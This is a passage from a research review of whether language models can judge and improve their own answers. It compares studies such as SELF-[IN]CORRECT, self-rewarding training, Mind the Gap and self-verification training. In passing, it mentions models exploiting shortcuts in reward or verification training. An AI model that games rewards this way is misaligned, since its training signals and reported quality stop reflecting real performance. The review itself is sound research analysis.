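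The evidence from the model's own scores is weaker. In one example, the model makes five attempts at an acronym for "Atmospheric Aerosols and Optics Data Library" and scores them 15, 14, 17, 14 and 12 out of 25. The highest score goes to AEROLIB. Madaan and colleagues had already reported that acronyms can get worse from one round to the next, so they had the model score its attempts in order to select a good one instead of taking the last. Uneven scores are compatible with an improvement if the process ends by choosing AEROLIB.

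The preference rate doesn't measure the same thing as DG-DIFF, although Jiang and colleagues treat it as an extension of their main test. DG-DIFF measures how good the model's choices are, using an outside score, while the preference rate is only how often the model chose the revision. If the revision is better in 54 of 100 pairs, a perfect judge would prefer it 54 times. But if it is better in all 100, choosing it 54 times is little better than guessing.

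Someone else would have to judge the same pairs to tell these cases apart. The nearest available comparison is dialogue, where judges in the original study preferred the refined replies 60% to 75% of the time, depending on the model. If the revisions in the rerun were equally good, a preference rate of 52.4% would mean the model often failed to recognise an improvement. But the original study compared final replies with first ones, while the rerun compared consecutive versions, which are likely to differ less. Jiang and colleagues also do not name the model they used or give the number of pairs.

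### Self-rewarding training

In self-rewarding training, a model's judgements go into its own training data. Yuan and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, started with LLaMA-2 70B and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of judging answers. They then repeated the following steps:

1. The model writes four candidates for each new instruction, at a temperature of 0.7.
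2. It scores each candidate out of five, three times over, and the three scores are averaged.
3. The candidates with the highest and lowest averages form a pair, unless the two are equal.
4. A method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to make the higher-scored answer more probable relative to the lower-scored one.

Over two rounds of this training, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following benchmark judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. Its agreement with human rankings of answers rose from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%. Its answers also more than doubled in length, which Yuan and colleagues note may have raised the win rate. Accuracy on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%, and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) likewise describes existing self-rewarding methods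 as weak in mathematics.

Jiang and colleagues say their findings do not challenge this success. They argue that self-rewarding training only has to correctly order two answers from the extremes of "a larger set of generations", whereas their own test requires a model to find the single best answer. But both studies used four candidates, so the set was no larger than theirs. The distinction also matters less than they suggest, because a model that always ranks the worst candidate last never picks it as the best, so its DG-DIFF should be positive too.

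The difference is more likely due to training in judging. To make the judging examples, Yuan and colleagues had the model score answers and kept only the judgements that agreed with human rankings. Training on these examples raised the model's agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7% before any self-rewarding began. DPO can also average over thousands of pairs (3,964 in the first round), so a judge only slightly better than chance might still provide a useful signal.

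Jiang and colleagues see diminishing returns in Yuan and colleagues' results and suggest that poor discrimination may be the cause, since a model that judges answers worse than it generates them will struggle to keep improving at both. But the published gains slowed little between rounds. The AlpacaEval win rate rose by 5.4 points in the first round and 5.1 in the second, and the MT-Bench score rose by 0.23 and then 0.24. Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off eventually but stopped too early to find out.

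Later work gives the conjecture some support. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) identifies the lack of training for the judge as a major limitation of the original method. It therefore has the model also evaluate its own judgements and learn from those evaluations. The resulting model agreed better with human judges and followed instructions better than one trained by self-rewarding alone. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, also notes that a judge that does not improve limits the quality of feedback.

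But training the judge did not remove the slowdown. Another survey, *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), reports that the gains from meta-rewarding also shrink in later rounds, probably because the model's answers drift from the human-written ones. That explanation does not require models to judge worse than they generate.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* that, under certain assumptions, repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor start, with the initial model's influence shrinking exponentially each round. Their reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. Training on this reward raises the probability of answers the model already considers likely, and a step counts as a failure when the most likely answer has a probability of one half or less. A model could succeed by this standard while assigning a higher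 probability to a wrong answer, so the proof does not settle whether poor judgement limits self-rewarding.

### Limits that Jiang and colleagues acknowledge

Jiang and colleagues describe S_gen and S_disc as proxies for two very different abilities. A discrimination prompt is always longer than a generation prompt because it contains all the candidates, and the extra length may make the task harder. They could not test this simply by padding the generation prompt, since irrelevant text might affect the answers in other ways. Models may also be biased towards certain positions or labels in a list, though changing the order of the candidates made little difference. They also did not try ranking candidates by the probability the model assigns to each, a method that can favour fluent text over correct text.

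The study also covers only part of self-correction, since it does not examine how well models write critiques or produce new answers after judging the old ones. Jiang and colleagues argue that a model must discriminate well before it can do either reliably. They deliberately kept the choice among answers simple and left out more elaborate methods, such as splitting a problem into parts or verifying each answer.

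The paper's conclusion raises concerns about self-improvement "on any task", which is broad for a study of four benchmarks. Elsewhere the authors are more careful and say they do not claim that models can never discriminate better than they generate. They cite work suggesting that fine-tuning on examples of corrected answers can improve discrimination but may reduce a model's general ability, and they leave open whether training can improve discrimination without that reduction.

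## December 2024 to 2026: new measurements and models trained to check themselves

Eight months after SELF-[IN]CORRECT was first released, researchers at Amazon, Carnegie Mellon and Harvard published a larger study of how much models gain from judging their own answers. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025) found that most models above the smallest sizes gain a few points in mathematics.

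### Filtering 128 answers per question

Their measure is the generation-verification gap, the gain in expected score when a verifier's judgements filter or reweight a model's answers:

gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g) − J(f)

Here f is the model that answers, g is the model that verifies, and J is the expected score. When f and g are the same model, the gap measures how much the model gains from its own judgement. DG-DIFF is the special case in which the model keeps one of four candidates.

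The relative gap divides the gain on each question by the largest gain still possible, then averages over the questions. If filtering raises the share of correct answers to a question from 90% to 95%, the gap is 5 points and the relative gap is 50%. A rise from 10% to 15% is also a gap of 5 points, but the relative gap is under 6%. This makes the relative gap fairer than DG-DIFF to strong models, which have little room to improve. It still counts questions that the model never gets right, where no filter can help.

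Song and colleagues tested 21 base models on GSM8K. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question at a temperature of 0.7. It then judged the answers in three ways:

- **Probability:** the model labels an answer "Correct" or "Incorrect", and the probability of "Correct" is the answer's score. This is close to Kadavath and colleagues' P(True).
- **Written reasoning:** the model justifies its judgement in up to 50 words, then gives a mark out of ten or a verdict.
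- **Tournament:** the model compares answers in pairs, and the winners go on to the next round.

The table compares the gaps on GSM8K with DG-DIFF for four base models that both studies tested. All figures are in percentage points.

| Model | DG-DIFF (2024 study) | Gap: probability, top fifth kept | Gap: written mark of at least 8 | Gap: five tournament rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | −0.6 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
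| LLaMA-2 70B | 2.2 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | −3.6 | 5.3 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 1.1 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

With written reasoning, every model above 7 billion parameters gained roughly 1 to 4 points. The probability method was less stable, and with one threshold Alibaba's Qwen-1.5 14B lost 5.6 points. Song and colleagues conclude that small models, including LLaMA-2 7B, cannot improve themselves. But in their table that model's gaps range from 0.0 to 2.3 points. Qwen-1.5 0.5B is a clearer example of a model that fails to improve, with six of its eight gaps below zero.

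The studies hardly disagree about the two 70B models. Both found gains, and the 2024 significance tests would usually have missed gains of 2 or 3 points on GSM8K. LLaMA-2 7B gained little from written reasoning and lost slightly in the 2024 study, which fits the idea that a model needs some minimum ability before it can judge answers at all.

The two studies contradict each other on LLaMA-3 8B, which lost 3.6 points in the 2024 study and gained 2 to 5 in the newer one. The difference probably comes from the method, since model size can't explain it. In the 2024 study, the model had to compare four solutions at once, and invalid replies could lower its score. In the newer study, it judged one or two solutions at a time.

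Part of the newer gain may also come from checking format. The written-reasoning prompts tell the model to mark a solution down if it lacks a set phrase introducing the final answer. A model could follow that instruction without checking any mathematics.

The newer results don't overturn the 2024 losses for the LLaMA-2 Chat models. Jiang and colleagues also had those models score candidates separately, which did not help. Song and colleagues excluded chat models from their main experiments because the additional training makes results harder to interpret. They also did not compare filtering with majority voting.

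### Do stronger models judge themselves better?

With written marks, the four Qwen-2 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, had gaps of 0.6, 2.8, 2.0 and 2.1 points. Their relative gaps rose with model size, from 1.6% to 10.0%, 13.7% and 14.3%. Song and colleagues conclude that the relative gap grows with the computation used in a model's initial training, perhaps in proportion to its logarithm.

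Some of this growth occurred because accuracy rose from 26% to 82% across the four models, which made a two-point gain a larger share of the improvement still possible. The relative gap was smaller for Qwen-1.5 7B than for the 4B version, however, and the chat versions of Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2.5 did not follow the trend either.

When one model judged another's answers, the gap grew as the verifier got stronger and shrank as the answering model got stronger, because a stronger model's errors are harder to detect. A larger model judging its own answers is a better verifier, but its errors are also harder to detect, which may be why the absolute gap does not grow steadily with model size.

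*Mind the Gap* also directly tests the argument from P and NP. The models attempted 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution only requires looking for repeated digits and comparing the grid with the original clues. Most models gained nothing from checking, which matches GPT-4's failure at checking graph colourings. The main exception was Qwen-2 72B, which got 8.8% of all its attempts right but 25.8% of those it kept after checking.

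*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) is the strongest recent support for the 2024 result. It compares how models judge their own answers, answers from related models and answers from other model families, and it includes models with further training in reasoning. Self-verification brought little gain on any task. Stronger models were less effective at verifying their own answers but more effective at verifying those of other families.

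Models also often favoured solutions that resembled their own reasoning, and training in reasoning could make this bias worse. This would explain why a model can judge other models' work well but its own poorly. The smaller gain in stronger models conflicts with the rising relative gap, although a gain measured in percentage points would tend to shrink anyway as accuracy approaches 100%.

### Repeated rounds of self-improvement

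Song and colleagues also trained Qwen-1.5 models on their own filtered answers and repeated the process. On GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. On MATH, a harder benchmark, this took four rounds.

The answers also became less varied after training. A model was more likely to be right in a few attempts but less likely to find the right answer at least once in many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the model failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones that it had accepted. A further test supports this, since variety fell when the 72B model judged the 7B model's training answers but not when they were filtered with the benchmark's correct answers. This explanation is more specific than the one Jiang and colleagues had for the diminishing returns they suspected in self-rewarding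 training.

### Recognising a fact and recalling it

Song and colleagues expected no gain on factual questions, since a model that has not learned a fact can neither state it nor check it. On Natural Questions, a trivia benchmark, no model gained more than 0.8 points, and one lost 2.3. They tested only the probability method, so written reasoning might have produced larger gains. The result agrees with the 2024 study, where most models gained almost nothing on TriviaQA.

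Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, used a different kind of test and found a large gap between recognising facts and recalling them. They invented 150 facts, for example that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They fine-tuned eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on ten sentences about each fact. During training, they asked the models to state each fact, accept the true answer and reject a false one.

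All eight models learned to verify the invented facts before they could state them. In most, the gap closed with more training. When training continued on unrelated facts, the models' ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly. Davidson and colleagues then replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one. The models switched to stating the new answer but accepted both answers as correct; the new sentences did not indicate that the old answer was now false.

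Davidson and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models on three sets of real data from 2002 to 2024: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and lottery numbers. The table shows average percentages across the three sets for the largest model in each family.

| Model and reasoning effort | States the right answer | Accepts a true answer | Rejects a false answer |
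|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, low | 45 | 82 | 64 |
| GPT 5.4, medium | 45 | 90 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 65 | 82 | 83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, medium | 64 | 86 | 84 |

More reasoning did not help either model recall facts, and it made GPT 5.4 more likely to accept both true and false answers. The models also confused old and new answers, though less severely, on questions about the weekly Billboard song chart. They were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that had held the given rank a week earlier or later.

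The columns are not directly comparable. If half the statements are true, a model that accepts every statement is right half the time, but no similar shortcut lets a model produce the correct score of a basketball game.

Accepting a true fact that someone else supplies also differs from choosing among one's own answers. A model early in training may recognise a fact that it almost never states. All four of its own candidates would then be wrong, and its DG-DIFF would be zero however well it verified. The false answers differ too, because Davidson and colleagues made false basketball scores by shifting the true ones by 1 to 10 points instead of using the model's own errors.

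Davidson and colleagues found that, for basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 stated the right score 50% of the time, accepted the true score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. If it judged its own answers equally well, it would choose correctly between one right and one wrong candidate about 84% of the time. This assumes that its two judgements were independent and that it guessed whenever it accepted both or neither. The gain would be far larger than any in the 2024 study. Davidson and colleagues give a formula for the case where a model judges its own answers, but they did not test selection among several.

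They suggest that Song and colleagues found no gap on Natural Questions because the models had seen the facts often enough to recall them as reliably as they recognized them. That is hard to reconcile with Qwen-2 72B's score of only 41% on the questions. The difference between the two tasks seems a better explanation.

### Training models to judge their own work

Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Chinese open model with 560 billion parameters. According to the report, even advanced reasoning models that write good solutions are often poor at judging whether those solutions are correct. Meituan therefore added self-verification to the model's reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts. When the model's problem-solving stops improving, it spends a phase judging its own recent attempts, especially hard cases. How much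 these judgements count depends on the quality of the attempts, to discourage shortcuts.

Meituan reports faster training and better solutions but does not give separate figures for the effect. The report also calls verification the easier task, partly because it typically earns higher rewards. But a model can earn some of the reward for a yes-or-no judgement by guessing.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, measured the effect in smaller models. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on mathematics problems, as follows:

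1. The model writes eight solutions to each problem.
2. A program labels each solution right or wrong by comparing its final answer with the reference answer.
3. The researchers discard unusable solutions and problems that the model never solved, then select equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.
4. The model judges each selected solution and earns a reward if its judgement matches the label.

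This training never rewards the model for solving a problem. For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained a second set of copies of the models only to solve problems, and a third set alternately on both tasks. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, with average solution length in tokens in brackets.

| Model | Trained to solve | Trained to verify | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
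| 1.5B | 20.2% (1,604) | 21.7% (1,227) | 22.7% |
| 3B | 28.5% (3,273) | 29.5% (1,936) | 29.4% |
| 7B | 38.9% (4,458) | 38.4% (1,152) | 40.3% |

Models trained only to verify solutions solved problems about as well as those trained to solve them, and with shorter solutions. Chen and colleagues argue that training a model to solve problems does not, in turn, make it a better verifier. Their results for judging another model's solutions support this only in part. Training to solve left the 1.5B model's accuracy as a judge almost unchanged, at 46%, and lowered the 3B model's from 60% to 55%. But it raised the 7B model's from 64% to 69%, almost as much as training to verify did.

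They also tested whether adding the 1.5B model's own judgements to a majority vote improved accuracy. Before the model was trained to verify, adding them raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, from 52.2% to 52.4%, but lowered it on another benchmark from 14.3% to 10.7%. After that training, adding them raised accuracy on MATH500 from 55.2% to 56.4%, or by six problems, and made no difference on the other benchmark.

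These gains are small, but the model used no outside help when it answered. It had outside help only during training, from correct labels, as in Saunders and colleagues' experiments, so the result does not show that a model can become a better judge from its own judgements alone. Chen and colleagues tested only mathematics, on models with at most 7 billion parameters.

### More checking at answer time

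A model can also check its answers more thoroughly without further training. One prompt in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025), a study of large-scale sampling and verification, has the model quote each sentence of a proof, comment on it and work through any difficult algebra in small steps. The model may also compare the sentence with the same step in another solution.

In LongCat's "Heavy Thinking" mode, the model makes several attempts at a problem in parallel, and a second stage then reads the resulting answers and writes a final one. The same model can do both stages, and Meituan gave the second its own reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose from 78.6% to 86.8% on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad mathematics problems, and from 80.5% to 85.2% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions.

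Meituan reports that this mode consistently beats majority voting, by a margin that grows with computation. This is the strongest result here in favour of models that assess their own attempts. But the second stage can write a new answer as well as choose an existing one, so the gain does not measure how well the model chooses among its answers. In the mathematics tests, the model could also run code, which gave it an outside check on its calculations.

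### Help from other models and from people

In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) improved three small models without using correct answers or human feedback. The models answer a question in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer serves as the reference. The other models then train on their own answers. The update is larger when an answer did little to make the reference more likely. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.2 to 4.3 points on three mathematics benchmarks, and the average generation-verification gap shrank by 26% to 40%.

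The gain comes from several different models, so it is not evidence that one model can judge itself. It is also not obvious why the method works, because the published formula makes each model more likely to repeat its own answer, most strongly when that answer fits the reference poorly.

People can supply information that a model lacks. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested this on 2,000 responses with planted flaws. A large model fixed the problem in 86.3% of cases without feedback and 95.6% with it. For a small model, the figures were 42.7% and 77.9%. The large model may have more trouble finding its own mistakes than these planted ones.

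*Feedback Friction* (2025) found that models resist outside feedback, so even good feedback does not guarantee a good revision. The paper ruled out the model's confidence, its familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning as causes. Changing how the models sampled their answers helped only modestly.
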